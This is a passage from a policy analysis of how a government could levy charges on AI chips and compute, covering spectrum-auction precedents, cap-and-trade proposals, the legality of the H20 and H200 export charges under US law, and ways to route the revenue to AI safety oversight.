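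Under the FCC's rules, a missed installment automatically canceled a license. The commission took the licenses back and resold them in January 2001 for more than $16 billion, according to Urgent Communications' *FCC v. NextWave*. NextWave sued, and in 2003 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 8–1 in its favor, holding that bankruptcy law forbids a government agency to revoke a license merely because a bankrupt company has not paid such a debt. Justice Breyer, dissenting, asked why the government alone should "find it impossible to repossess a product" when a buyer stops paying, UPI (2003) reported.

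The FCC stopped offering installments in 1997 and now helps small companies by giving them a discount on their bids. Under the rules in the FCC's *Auction of Advanced Wireless Services (AWS-3) Licenses Closes* (2026), winners put down 20% within ten business days and pay the balance two weeks later. They receive a license only after paying in full. A winner who defaults owes a 20% penalty, plus the difference if the next sale brings a lower price.

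An up-front auction would have been risky for anyone exporting chips to China. A company that had bid billions in December 2025 for the right to sell H200s there would have lost most of the money when Beijing limited imports. With a royalty, the seller owes nothing until it makes a sale, so the government shares the risk.

### Why chips differ from spectrum and oil

*The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute* (Salmon, 2025) likens computing power to oil and spectrum and argues that trading it as a commodity would attract investment. The comparison is weaker as an argument for a levy, because the government owns the oil under federal land and manages the airwaves for the public. Buyers of those resources are paying for something public, but Nvidia develops its chips at its own expense.

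Computing power also differs from spectrum in supply. Nobody can create more C-band frequencies, and two companies that use the same ones in the same place interfere with each other, so some companies have to go without. Chipmakers can build more factories, and one company's chips do not stop another's from working.

A government can therefore auction permission to export chips or to train models, but it first has to make that permission scarce by capping the number of permits. A cap on chips would raise prices by keeping some off the market, even if the government gave the permits away. This weakens a common defense of auctions, which is that they don't raise prices for customers. Kwerel and Strack argue that phone companies can't pass the cost of their licenses on to customers, because competition sets prices whatever each company paid, and they cite evidence that companies with free licenses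 charged no less than those that had bought theirs. But they assume that the government is selling as much spectrum as it can.

### What a government could auction

Suppose BIS offered permits to export 100,000 H200s to China, where buyers would pay up to $45,000 for a chip that sells elsewhere for $30,000. If many companies made the H200, they would bid each permit up to nearly $15,000. But only Nvidia makes it, and AMD is the only other large exporter of comparable chips, so Nvidia could probably win the permits for little more than the minimum bid. If the Chinese customers had to buy the permits instead, Nvidia could raise its price toward $45,000, leaving them little to spend on permits.

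The government could set a high reserve price, the lowest bid it will accept, but then officials would again be choosing the price themselves. *Analyzing the Airwaves Auction* (McAfee and McMillan, 1996) reports that designers of the spectrum auctions also considered reserve prices and royalties.

Auctions also pose a security problem. The phone company that bids most for a frequency will probably serve the most customers with it, but the Chinese company that bids most for H200s may have the most worrying plans for them. BIS would have to screen every bidder before the auction and every buyer in any later resale.

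Most published proposals concern permits to build or use computing power at home:

| Proposal | What the permits cover | How companies get them |
|---|---|---|
| Christoph | Computing for high-stakes training runs | Auction, then trading |
| Bornstein and Bedi | Power used to run models for customers | Free allocation, then trading |
| Larsen and colleagues' "Plan A" | Production of computing hardware and robots | Sale to the highest bidder, then trading |

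*What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, 2026) outlines a permit system modelled on the European Union's carbon market. A regulator would cap the total computing used for the largest training runs, and independent evaluators would give each developer a risk multiplier. If permits were priced at $10 million per 10²⁵ calculations, a developer with a multiplier of 0.5 would pay $50 million for a run of 10²⁶ calculations, and one with a multiplier of 2 would pay $200 million.

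This gives developers a direct reason to invest in safeguards, which a flat charge on computing does not. In this example, $150 million also depends on the evaluators' judgment, so companies would put the evaluators under heavy pressure. Christoph acknowledges that developers might split their runs to stay below the threshold, and that Europe issued too many carbon permits at first, which made the price crash. Emissions covered by the European scheme have since fallen by about 47%.

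In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Marco Bornstein and Amrit Singh Bedi want to save energy and help smaller companies, and they exempt training altogether. Each company would receive free allowances according to this formula:

allowances = the company's computing × benchmark power per calculation × adjustment factor

A company that uses less power per calculation than the benchmark could sell its surplus allowances. The paper proves that a company uses less computing when it can trade allowances at a given price, but the proof would apply equally to a tax of the same amount. The formula gives more allowances to companies that do more computing, so it does not fix the total number of allowances and works more like an efficiency standard than a cap.

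"Plan A" is part of a scenario in which countries agree to limit AI-enabled industry to special economic zones. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) compares Plan A's permits to a tax on capital, with the proceeds shared among citizens. The permits would be harder to evade than an ordinary tax because companies would have to buy them before building anything.

### Fees compared with caps

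Under a fee, the government fixes the price and companies decide how much computing to use. Under a cap, the government fixes the quantity and trading sets the price. If officials knew exactly what computing was worth to every company, they could reach the same result either way. In "Prices vs. Quantities" (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman asked which method does less damage when they guess wrong. For straight-line relationships, his answer comes to:

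advantage of a fee = σ² × (b − h) / 2b²

Here σ² measures how uncertain officials are about companies' demand, b is how steeply the value of an extra unit falls as companies use more, and h is how steeply the harm from an extra unit rises. The fee is better if b is larger than h, and the cap is better if h is larger.

Suppose a country's inspectors can supervise 100 large training runs a year. Above that number they start to miss things, and expected harm jumps by $20 billion. Officials set a fee of $50 million per run, which they expect to limit companies to 90 runs. Demand is 20% stronger than they expected, so companies start 108. The government collects an extra $900 million, but the public bears an additional $20 billion in expected harm. If officials had instead issued 100 permits, the stronger demand would only have raised the permit price.

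Suppose instead that each run causes $50 million of harm, however many others there are. The companies were willing to pay the fee for the 18 extra runs, so those runs are worth at least as much to them as the harm they cause. A cap of 90 would have blocked the extra runs for no good reason.

If the danger from AI jumps at some level of computing power, a cap is safer, as long as officials can set it below that level. They may not know what the level is, and they would have to keep lowering the cap as algorithms improve.

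A cap on total computing could also fail to prevent the danger from a single enormous training run. If permits are tradable, the richest developer can buy most of them and train a model larger than any before. The government would need a separate limit on the size of each run, or on how many permits one company may hold. The FCC used to have a similar limit on how much spectrum one company could hold in an area.

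### Who pays a 25% charge

*AI Cap-and-Trade* values an Nvidia H100 at $30,000. Suppose a similar chip costs $7,500 to make, a single company sells it, and the government takes 25% of the price. How much of the charge buyers pay depends on whether the seller can change how many chips it sells and on how buyers respond to a higher price.

If the factories can make only 100 chips and $30,000 is the highest price at which they will all sell, the seller can't raise the price without leaving some unsold, so it pays the whole $7,500 itself. It still makes $15,000 on each chip, so it has no reason to stop selling.

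If the seller can choose how many to make, it will sell fewer at a higher price. It keeps only 75 cents of each dollar, so it now needs $10,000 of the price to cover its $7,500 cost. Suppose that demand falls in a straight line and reaches zero at $52,500, which makes $30,000 the most profitable price before the charge. The best price is always halfway between that top price and the amount needed to cover the cost:

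($52,500 + $10,000) ÷ 2 = $31,250

Buyers pay $1,250 more, and the seller bears most of the charge. A different kind of demand gives a very different result. If buyers always cut their purchases by the same percentage for each 1% rise in price, the seller always charges four times the amount it needs to cover its cost, and the price goes to $40,000. The table shows what happens to a business that sold 100 chips and made a profit of $2.25 million before the charge:

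| Case | Buyer pays | Charge per chip | Chips sold | Government collects | Seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed supply | $30,000 | $7,500 | 100 | $750,000 | $1.50 million |
| Supply responds, straight-line demand | $31,250 | $7,813 | 94 | $738,000 | $1.51 million |
| Supply responds, constant-percentage demand | $40,000 | $10,000 | 68 | $681,000 | $1.53 million |
| Straight-line demand, but the charge falls on a declared value of $7,500 | $30,938 | $1,875 | 96 | $180,000 | $2.07 million |

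The seller loses about a third of its profit in each of the first three rows, but what buyers pay and how many chips they get differ greatly.

A charge on sales to only one country can raise the price there even when total supply is fixed. If American customers would buy the same chips at $30,000 with no charge, the seller will ask Chinese customers for $40,000, because that leaves it $30,000 after the 25% charge.

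In the last row, the importer declares the chip at its manufacturing cost, as customs rules might allow under the H200 tariff. The government then collects about a quarter of what it does in the second row, but the buyer's price still rises by three quarters as much ($938 instead of $1,250). A charge on the sale price comes largely out of the seller's margin, whereas a charge on the manufacturing cost acts like an increase in that cost, part of which the seller passes on to the buyer. A government could avoid this by setting an official reference price for each taxed chip, as Norway does for crude oil, and updating it as market prices change.

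## Finding a legal basis in the United States

Three rules limit what the US government can charge on exported chips. The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) bars fees in connection with license applications. Only Congress can impose taxes, though it can delegate part of that power. The Constitution's Export Clause stops even Congress from taxing exports. No statute authorized the 15% share of H20 sales, which probably also violated the ban on license fees. The 25% tariff on the H200 rests on a statute but may effectively be an export tax. No court is known to have ruled on either charge.

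### The ban on license fees

Under the U.S. Code, "no fee may be charged in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of an application for an export license or other authorization, so the Bureau of Industry and Security can't charge even a small filing fee.

The Congressional Research Service found no court decision that interprets this sentence, and lawyers can read it in two ways. On a narrow reading, it covers only charges for processing the application. The text just before it gives this reading some support, because there Congress urges officials to decide within about 30 days and to tell applicants where their applications stand, so it may have been thinking only about the burden of applying. On a broad reading, the sentence bans any money the government demands in return for a license. Dong (2026), in *Trump’s Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge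 Them*, argues for the broad reading and counts a percentage of sales as a fee. Dong works for Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a group that wants someone to sue.

The H20 payment would probably fail on either reading. Trump presented it as the price of releasing the chips, and if approval of an application depends on a payment, the payment is hard to separate from officials' "consideration" of the application. Nvidia's general counsel cited the ban when he refused to pay.

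The H200 tariff is a harder case because customs officers collect it under a different law and BIS itself charges nothing. Dong calls this separation "formal, not functional", since the government has only moved collection from licensing to customs. Cameron reports that Huang told House members the arrangement let Nvidia ship its chips to China in return for payment, which helps Dong's argument. The Congressional Research Service also thinks that "in connection with" arguably covers a fee that the government collects under another statute.

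The tariff's defenders can answer that the duty and the license requirement do not always apply to the same chips. A company that imports H200s for a small American data center might owe the duty without needing an export license. A company that made such chips in the United States and sold them to China would need a license but owe no duty. Neither situation seems common.

Getting a court to enforce the ban is also difficult. ECRA exempts BIS from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that companies normally use to challenge federal agencies. Dong argues that judges can still step in when an agency plainly violates a prohibition that is "clear and mandatory". Plaintiffs in two earlier suits against BIS could not point to such a prohibition, but the fee ban would be one. The Supreme Court discourages these claims, however, and in *NRC v. Texas* (2025) compared them to a Hail Mary pass,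 a losing football team's last-minute long throw. Such a claim would be stronger against the H20 payment than against the tariff. If lawyers can reasonably disagree about whether the tariff is a license fee, a judge may decide that the violation isn't plain.

### Who may impose a tax

The Constitution gives Congress the power to "lay and collect Taxes, Duties, Imposts and Excises". The president and federal agencies can collect money only where Congress has allowed it. A 1952 law allows agencies in general to charge for their services.

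The Supreme Court limited the 1952 law in *National Cable Television Association v. United States* (1974). The FCC had charged cable television companies 30 cents a year per subscriber to recover the cost of regulating them. The Court said that an agency may charge a company for a particular benefit the company receives, such as a permit. But some of the FCC's work benefited the public, and charging the companies for that part would look like a tax. To avoid the constitutional problem, the justices read the law as allowing only fees.

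Dong uses this case against the H20 payment, which depended on Nvidia's revenue, not on what BIS spent on the company's applications. The Court also mentioned the "value to the recipient" as a measure of a proper fee, but it used that phrase to hold fees down. A defender could still cite it, because permission to sell in China is very valuable. But the federal appeals court in Washington later held that an agency can't charge more than its service reasonably costs. In any case, ECRA's specific ban would override the general law of 1952.

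The president relies on Section 232 for the H200. The commerce secretary must first find that a product is entering the country "in such quantities or under such circumstances" as to threaten national security. The president may then "adjust the imports".

In *Federal Energy Administration v. Algonquin SNG* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a president can adjust imports by charging for them. President Ford had raised the license fee on imported oil, initially by $1 a barrel, to make the country less dependent on it. The Court unanimously rejected his opponents' argument that the law allowed only limits on quantity, but it added that the law does not authorize every measure with "even a remote impact on imports".

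The president had imposed tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets him regulate imports in an emergency. On February 20, 2026, the Court held in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that this law does not authorize tariffs, and contrasted it with Section 232, which does. The H200 tariff therefore has a stronger legal basis than the emergency tariffs had. But the ruling weakens the legal case for the H20 payment, because a court that won't find a power to tax in a law about regulating imports is unlikely to find one in a law about controlling exports.

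The remaining doubt about Section 232 is whether the H200 tariff adjusts imports at all. Ford wanted to reduce oil imports, but the BIS rule requires H200s to enter the country, since officials will otherwise presume they should refuse the export license. The Congressional Research Service suggests that the government may be "adjusting imports to impose tariffs", the reverse of what the law permits.

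The official reason for the tariff doesn't fit it well either. The proclamation cites America's dependence on foreign chips but exempts nearly every chip that Americans would use. A tariff on chips that are in the country only for testing does little to reduce that dependence. The commerce secretary's report also reached the president four months after the White House announced the first version of the arrangement. Section 232 requires the government to publish such a report but sets no deadline, and this one was not public in March 2026.

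The Congressional Research Service lists several replies. The tariff might fall on some chips that stay in the country. It might also encourage companies to make their export chips in the United States, since the tariff would not apply to those chips. Courts have also traditionally deferred to presidents on tariffs. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for trade cases, upheld the steel tariffs of Trump's first term against several challenges. Courts may defer less now, because in *Loper Bright* (2024) the Supreme Court told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means.

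A wider tariff on semiconductors would help the government's case, because the duty on H200s would look more like part of a plan to bring factories back to the United States. Commerce Secretary Lutnick said in September 2026 that such a tariff was coming, with exemptions for companies that commit to manufacturing in the country, according to Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*. The government would still have to explain why it requires exporters to bring the chips into the country.

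### What counts as a tax on exports

The Export Clause provides that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles ..." Southern delegates insisted on it at the Constitutional Convention of 1787 because they feared that a northern majority in Congress would tax their crops. The clause does not prohibit export bans, so the government can refuse Nvidia a license, but it cannot grant one and tax the exported chips.

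The Supreme Court has read the Export Clause broadly, as barring taxes on exported goods and on services closely tied to exporting them, such as insurance for the voyage. The main exception is a user fee, which is a charge for a service the exporter receives.

The leading case on user fees is the Supreme Court's *United States v. United States Shoe Corp* (1998). Congress had required exporters, importers and domestic shippers to pay 0.125% of the value of their cargo into a fund for harbor upkeep. The government called this a user fee, but the justices unanimously ruled that it was a tax, because the value of a cargo is a poor guide to how much the exporter uses the harbor. Harbor use depends on things like the size of the ship, how long it stays and how much dredging it needs. A ship carrying $100 million of medicine would have owed $125,000, while an identical ship carrying $2 million of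 grain would have owed $2,500 for using the same channel.

The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, applied the same reasoning to oil in *Trafigura Trading v. United States* (2022). Crude oil exporters had to pay 8 cents a barrel, later 9 cents, into a fund for oil spills. Dong explains that courts consider whether a charge depends on the quantity or value of the exports, and how closely it is connected to the government services the exporter gets. The total oil charge rose with the number of barrels exported. The fund paid for spills all over the country, whoever caused them, so an exporter that had never spilled oil was paying mostly for spills caused by others.

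The courts struck down charges on exports that funded harbor maintenance and oil spill cleanup, even though both are worthy causes that benefit exporters. Government Executive (1998) reported that the harbor ruling cost the budget about $250 million a year. A levy on exported AI chips would be just as unlawful, even if all the revenue went to AI safety research. A 1% charge on a shipment of chips has no particular relation to the cost of testing AI models, and most of the people the testing protects are not exporters.

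The table shows where courts have drawn the line:

| Charge | Year of decision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Flat price for a stamp on each package of tobacco for export | 1876 | Constitutional, as a user fee |
| Stamp tax on bills of lading, the shipping documents for exports | 1901 | Unconstitutional |
| Stamp tax on insurance for export voyages | 1915 | Unconstitutional |
| General income tax on a company that mainly exported | 1918 | Constitutional |
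| Tax on premiums paid to foreign insurers, for export shipments | 1996 | Unconstitutional |
| 0.125% of the value of exported cargo, for harbors | 1998 | Unconstitutional |
| 8 or 9 cents per barrel of exported oil, for oil spills | 2022 | Unconstitutional |

Exporters still have to pay some charges. The Justice Department's brief in a later case, *CF Industries v. United States*, points out that the Supreme Court did not rule out an appropriate fee for using a port. The harbor tax also remained in force for imports and domestic cargo.

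### Whether the H200 tariff is an export tax

Lawmakers raised the Export Clause against the first arrangement within weeks, and Sánchez and colleagues quoted it in their letter of September 2025. The clause may not cover that payment, because the H20s would have gone straight from Taiwan to China and "exported from any State" may mean only goods that leave American soil. Dong concedes that some cases support that reading and that the Supreme Court has not settled the question.

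To impose the tariff, the administration sent the H200s through the United States, which created an import that the president could tax. But the chips then leave for China from an American state, so they are plainly American exports.

Dong argues that courts should look at how the charge works in practice. The Supreme Court struck down the 1915 insurance tax because exporters needed insurance, so a tax on the policy was in substance a tax on exporting. Exporters of H200s similarly need to bring the chips through the United States. The chips enter the country only because the government requires it on the way to China, and the duty is due when they enter.

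The Congressional Research Service sets out two defenses of the tariff. First, customs officers collect it when the chips arrive, before anyone exports them. Second, it doesn't apply only to exports to China, or to all of them, since it could cover some imported chips that stay in the United States and wouldn't cover American-made chips exported to China. The tariff may therefore be an ordinary import duty that happens to affect exporters.

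The mismatch is a weak defense, because the harbor tax also fell on imports and domestic cargo, and the Court still struck it down for exports. The timing is a better defense. The harbor tax fell on exports when they were loaded, whereas a tariff on arriving goods is the most familiar kind of import duty. Congress often lets companies reclaim duty on goods that they re-export, but nobody thinks the Constitution requires a refund every time. Trump's steel tariffs also rule out such refunds. Judges may worry that a ruling against the H200 tariff would give every re-exporter a constitutional claim.

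They could avoid this by ruling narrowly, since the government rarely makes importing goods a condition of selling them elsewhere. The evidence of what the government wanted is also unusually good. Trump said that the United States was "getting 25 percent of the chips in terms of the dollar value". Nvidia's general counsel testified that the administration wanted more money for the Treasury from H200 sales, according to *What Nvidia's Top Lawyer Told Congress About China Chip Sales* (Evans, 2026).

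The government could hardly call the tariff a user fee, and it has not tried to. The proclamation describes the duty as a percentage of value. A private laboratory does the testing, and it tests only a sample from each batch, while the duty applies to every chip. For chips declared at $25,000 each, the duty is $6.25 million on a batch of 1,000 and $62,500 on a batch of ten, though the licensing staff may have done about the same work for both.

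Senator Wyden and his House counterpart, Richard Neal, agree with Dong. In the November 12, 2026 letter that opened their investigation (Senate Finance Committee, 2026), they told Lutnick that the administration seemed to be masking "an unconstitutional export tax as a national security tariff action". They added that Congress wrote Section 232 to protect the country from dangerous imports, but Trump had used it to send powerful chips to companies with ties to the Chinese military. The letter cites no court decisions on export taxes. Its practical purpose was to make the Commerce Department preserve its records, including the unpublished Section 232 report. Shilov (2026) reports in *Congressman accuses Nvidia, Trump of violating constitutional restrictions on GPU export fees* that Gregory Meeks, another senior House Democrat, accused the government in December of "trying to do something illegal".

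All of these critics oppose the policy or belong to the other party, and the neutral Congressional Research Service calls the outcome uncertain. Still, the case against the tariff looks somewhat stronger. The tariff's defenders rely mostly on when the duty is due, while the Supreme Court has usually given more weight to a charge's effect on exports.

### Who could sue, and why Nvidia hasn't

To sue in federal court, a plaintiff must have standing, which requires a concrete injury that the government's action caused and that a ruling could remedy.

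An importer that has paid the tariff clearly qualifies. It would sue in the Court of International Trade, which has jurisdiction over customs duties and also heard the harbor tax case. Nvidia is the obvious candidate, but it could lose more than it won. Suppose that an H200 costs $8,000 to make and sells in China for $25,000, with a duty of $6,250:

| Result | Nvidia's profit per chip |
|---|---|
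| Nvidia doesn't sue | $10,750 |
| Nvidia wins, and BIS keeps granting licenses | $17,000 |
| Nvidia wins, and BIS stops granting licenses | $0 |

Even if Nvidia were certain to win, it should sue only if it thought the chance of keeping its licenses was better than 63%:

$10,750 ÷ $17,000 ≈ 0.63

Trump agreed to the sales on the understanding that the government would get a share, so the chance may well be lower.

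That calculation changed in November 2026, when Nvidia stopped shipping these chips to China. It now has fewer sales to protect. Importers could seek refunds of the duty they have already paid, reportedly up to $955 million, and generally have two years to do so. But Nvidia would like permission to sell its better chips to China, and it depends on BIS for licenses to export to many other countries.

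Dong lists many other possible plaintiffs. Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei now face competition from Nvidia. Cloud companies such as Amazon and Oracle may lose Chinese customers who can buy chips instead of renting them. American buyers may wait longer or pay more because Nvidia is also serving China. Companies like Apple and Qualcomm compete with Nvidia for manufacturing capacity at TSMC. A plaintiff doesn't have to be in the same line of business, since oil companies once had standing to challenge a rule that helped biofuel makers.

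California might also sue over lost tax revenue. Dong gives the formula that most states use for corporate tax:

state tax = state rate × company's net income × (sales in the state ÷ all sales)

If a $600 million duty came entirely out of Nvidia's income, California's rate is 8.84% and a tenth of Nvidia's sales were there, the state would lose $5.3 million:

0.0884 × $600 million × 0.10 ≈ $5.3 million

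These theories depend on opposite guesses about what would happen without the charge. Huawei or Amazon would have to argue that the government would stop licensing chips if it couldn't collect its 25%, and California that the sales would go ahead duty-free. If the sales wouldn't go ahead without the charge, the arrangement has increased Nvidia's income and California is better off with it.

Competitors also have trouble showing that a ruling would help them. The tariff and the licensing rule are separate documents, so a court could cancel the tariff and leave the rule in force. Chips would then keep going to China at a lower cost to Nvidia. Dong answers that Trump's statements tie the licenses to the payments, which may be enough to start a case.

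The best plaintiff may be an American firm that paid the 25% tariff on H200s for a data center too small for the exemption, a possibility Dong doesn't mention. Its injury would be the tariff it paid, and it would have no Chinese license to lose. It could argue that the tariff exceeds the president's power under Section 232, but it could not easily use the Export Clause because its chips never left the country.

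Two Nvidia shareholders sued the company in Delaware on January 14, 2026, the day Trump signed the tariff proclamation. *Nvidia Sued In Del. For US 'Tax' On Chip Deal With China* (Montgomery, 2026) reports that they alleged possible conflicts of interest and unlawful agreements with the government. They argued that ECRA forbids the government to demand payment for a license. But they asked only to see company records, which shareholders often do before deciding whether to sue the directors, so a victory would leave the tariff in place. No outcome has been reported, and the later testimony that Nvidia never paid the 15% weakens any claim that its directors gave that money away.

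In March 2026, an Intel shareholder sued Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Department and Intel's chief executive. The suit seeks money over the sale of 10% of Intel to the government, according to Bloomberg Government's *Howard Lutnick, Intel CEO Sued Over Firm’s Sale of 10% to US* (2026).

### Rulings on other tariffs

Courts have been willing to rule against Trump's tariffs when somebody sues. After *Learning Resources*, the president imposed temporary tariffs under a law on balance-of-payments deficits. The Court of International Trade ruled against those tariffs too, and the government's appeal was before the Federal Circuit in September 2026, according to Law360's *Temporary Tariffs Exceeded Trump's Power, Fed. Circ. Told*.

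The trade court has also ordered refunds for every importer that paid illegal tariffs, including those that never sued. The government told the Federal Circuit in November that Supreme Court precedent forbids such a broad order, according to Law360's *CIT Can't Order Universal Tariff Refunds, Gov't Tells Fed. Circ*. Refunds are going ahead in the meantime. Customs officers cleared nearly 16 million imports in just over two weeks of the refund program's third phase, according to Law360's *CBP Clears Nearly 16M Imports In 3rd Tariff Refund Phase*.

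If the order survives, a similar one could follow a ruling against the chip tariff. A small data center company could then win the case, and Nvidia would get its money back without having sued.

Congress may act before any court does. In a December letter to Huang, Wyden and Elizabeth Warren note that they will chair the Senate's finance and banking committees in the new Congress (Senate Finance Committee, 2026). Committees can subpoena the records that Wyden has so far only asked Lutnick to preserve. Repealing the tariff would be harder, because Trump could veto the bill.

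### What Congress could enact

Congress can fix the missing authority but not the constitutional problem. It could amend Section 232 to permit a tariff like this one, or repeal the ban on license fees, and a percentage charge on chips exported from the United States would still face the Export Clause. These are the main alternatives:

| Charge | What Congress would have to do | Main legal limit |
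|---|---|---|
| Tax on chips or computing sold or used in the United States | Pass a tax law | It can't apply to exported goods |
| Fee for reviewing an export license | Amend ECRA | The fee must match the cost of the service |
| Higher tax on chip companies' profits | Amend the income tax | It can't single out profits from exports |
| Contribution at a rate that an agency sets | Say what the money is for and who pays | The law must guide and limit the agency |
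| Percentage of chip sales shipped directly from Taiwan to China | Pass a tax law and amend ECRA | Courts haven't settled whether the Export Clause applies |

A tax on domestic sales or use is the safest way to raise large sums. Like all revenue bills, the bill would have to start in the House of Representatives, and the tax would have to follow the same rules in every state. The tax should not fall on owning chips, because the Constitution requires Congress to divide a "direct" tax among the states by population, and the Supreme Court has treated taxes on land and personal property as direct. A federal tax on owning chips or data centers would invite a lawsuit, but a state could charge property tax on them. Senator Sanders's plan to collect half of a company's shares would also raise the question of whether the government was taxing property or taking it without compensation.

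The law should exempt exported chips, because the Constitution's Export Clause bars federal taxes on exported "articles" even when the same tax applies to domestic sales. In 1923 the Supreme Court ruled on a 3% federal tax on sporting goods. A manufacturer had sold baseballs and bats for a customer in Venezuela and delivered them to the ship. The Court held that the export had already begun, so the tax could not apply. A tax on American computing time rented to a foreign customer is probably safer, because computing time may not be an "article", though no leading case decides whether it is.

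The second option, a fee for reviewing licenses, would raise far less. Congress could keep the ban in ECRA and add an exception for fees no higher than the cost of reviewing an application and checking that the buyer follows the license conditions. Suppose that a review costs $40,000 and each visit to a buyer's data center costs $10,000. Tencent, with approval for 150,000 chips and perhaps 12 sites, would owe:

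$40,000 + (12 × $10,000) = $160,000

If those chips cost $25,000 each, the 25% tariff on them would be $937.5 million. A university buying ten chips for one site would owe $50,000, a fifth of the chips' price, so Congress might want a lower fee for simple applications.

Such a fee could pay for the work on Tencent's license, but it couldn't cover the whole budget of BIS. Much of the bureau's work, such as writing rules and catching smugglers, benefits the public. *National Cable* suggests that an agency needs clear permission from Congress to charge companies for that kind of work, and the Export Clause may forbid such charges on exports altogether.

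Other licensing offices differ on whether they charge fees. Under the U.S. Code's *Defense trade controls registration fees*, the State Department charges registration fees to companies in the arms trade and may spend them on reviewing licenses and monitoring compliance. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) currently charges nothing for export license applications. Its 2021 fee rule provided for such charges, but the agency later excluded this work from the costs it recovers from applicants, according to the NRC's *Fees*.

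Congress could also let an agency set the rate. The Supreme Court approved a system of this kind in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Telephone companies pay into a fund that subsidizes service for poor households, rural areas, schools and libraries. Every quarter the FCC works out the rate:

rate = expected cost of the subsidies ÷ companies' expected revenue from interstate and international calls

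By 2025 the rate was about 36%. Opponents argued that Congress had handed its taxing power to the FCC without setting a maximum. The Court ruled 6–3 that Congress did not need to set one. The law required the FCC to collect an amount "sufficient" for the program and described whom and what the program could subsidize, so the agency could not raise money for whatever it liked. The Court also declined to apply a stricter test to taxes than to other powers Congress delegates. Justice Gorsuch, dissenting with two colleagues, thought the limits were too vague to control what the agency could collect.

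A compute levy could copy this design. Congress would list the tasks, such as testing the most capable models and investigating accidents, and tell an agency to collect enough from domestic chip sales to pay for them. If the tasks cost $20 million in a quarter and taxable sales were $80 billion, the rate would be 0.025%. If sales fell by half, the rate would double and the budget would stay the same. A law that told the agency to charge whatever it thought reasonable for "AI safety" would be much easier to challenge, because it would limit neither the spending nor the rate.

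### Limits in trade law

Like the American rules, World Trade Organization (WTO) rules limit fees for handling imports and exports to the approximate cost of the service. In 1988 a panel under the earlier trade agreement ruled against an American customs fee because it was a percentage of value with no upper limit. Ordinary tariffs don't have to match a cost, but the United States promised in the 1990s to charge none on semiconductors and most computer equipment. It would therefore have to defend the H200 tariff as a security measure, a defense that WTO panels rejected for its steel tariffs in 2022. Members may tax exports unless they have promised otherwise, but a tax on exports to China alone would break the rule against treating members differently. These rules probably wouldn't stop a determined government, because the loser of a case can block the ruling by appealing to the WTO's appeals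 body, which has not functioned since 2019.

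## Getting the money to safety research and oversight

A levy on compute would pay for AI safety work only if Congress also let an agency spend the money on it. Fees on share sales and nuclear plants have covered the cost of American regulators for decades. But other levies with equally clear purposes built up large balances that Congress never released, including one for a nuclear waste site that never opened.

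### Where the money goes by default

The Miscellaneous Receipts Act, a law from 1849, stops agencies from getting around Congress by keeping the money they collect. An official who receives money for the government must deposit it in the Treasury "as soon as practicable without deduction for any charge or claim" (U.S. Code, *Custodians of money*). *Congressional Rules and Practices Concerning User Fees and Other Nonrevenue Collections* (Saturno, 2022) explains that the law applies unless another statute lets the agency keep the money. The H200 duties presumably went to the Treasury too.

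Fines for breaking the export rules show the effect. *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler 2026), the prepared testimony of the bureau's head, reports that the penalties BIS imposed rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. A single settlement with the equipment maker Applied Materials was worth $252 million. That is more than the bureau's whole budget for fiscal 2026, which the Senate Appropriations Committee puts at $235 million.

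Commerce Secretary Lutnick told a House subcommittee in April 2026 that new enforcement agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). The fines may cover the agents' cost to the Treasury, but BIS can't use them to hire anyone, so it had to ask Congress for nearly $152 million to add 290 agents and 23 support specialists.

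GAO, the office that audits the government for Congress, has applied the 1849 law strictly even to a regulator with its own fund. The Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight supervised the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and covered its costs by charging them. When the regulator collected money from outsiders involved in lawsuits, GAO decided that this money belonged to the Treasury. So a law that let an AI testing office keep its license fees might not let it keep other payments.

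### How Congress can reserve the money

Congress has several ways to make an exception, and they differ mainly in whether it must vote again before the agency can spend:

| Device | Where the money goes | Does Congress have to vote again? |
|---|---|---|
| Offsetting collection | Into the agency's own account | No, if the agency spends it on the account's purpose |
| Offsetting receipt | Into the Treasury, which counts it as a reduction in federal spending | Yes |
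| Revolving fund | Into a fund that also pays the costs of the service | No |
| Trust fund | Into a Treasury account with a named purpose | It depends on the law that created the fund |

The immigration service, for instance, charges extra to process some applications faster and can spend that money on the work without further approval. A revolving fund uses the money it takes in to pay for further operations. Budget Counsel's *Revolving Fund* describes the law behind such a fund as a permanent appropriation and notes that the Navy reportedly had one as early as 1878.

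"Trust fund" is the least informative of these names. A private trustee has to follow the terms of the trust, but Congress can change the terms of a federal trust fund at any time. The balance is mostly a record of what the Treasury owes the fund, because the government spends the cash on other things in the meantime.

Congress can make an exception to the 1849 rule in a few words. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science* (2026), a draft budget bill for fiscal 2027, would let BIS's sister agency for trade promotion keep $12 million in fees "notwithstanding section 3302", the section that contains the rule. The draft would also let BIS keep payments for materials and services it provides, such as training courses. BIS still couldn't charge for license applications, because the Export Control Reform Act forbids it.

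Whether Congress calls the levy a fee or a tax also affects how the budget counts the money. A fee counts as negative spending, so it can offset what an agency spends. The House Appropriations Committee's *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill* divides $77.3 billion among many agencies, but the Patent and Trademark Office's $5.16 billion doesn't come out of that total because applicants' fees cover it in full.

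A tax or tariff counts as revenue and does not make room for extra spending. A $1 billion AI program funded by a chip tax would still compete with NASA and the FBI for the same $77.3 billion, unless Congress wrote a special rule for it. Calling the tax a fee might not help. Saturno writes that the House may treat a "fee" as revenue if it could raise more than the cost of the service, or if the link between those who pay and those who benefit is weak. A levy on chip buyers for general AI safety research would probably be treated as revenue under that test, and the tax-writing committees would then take charge of the bill.

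### Share sales: a rate that follows the budget

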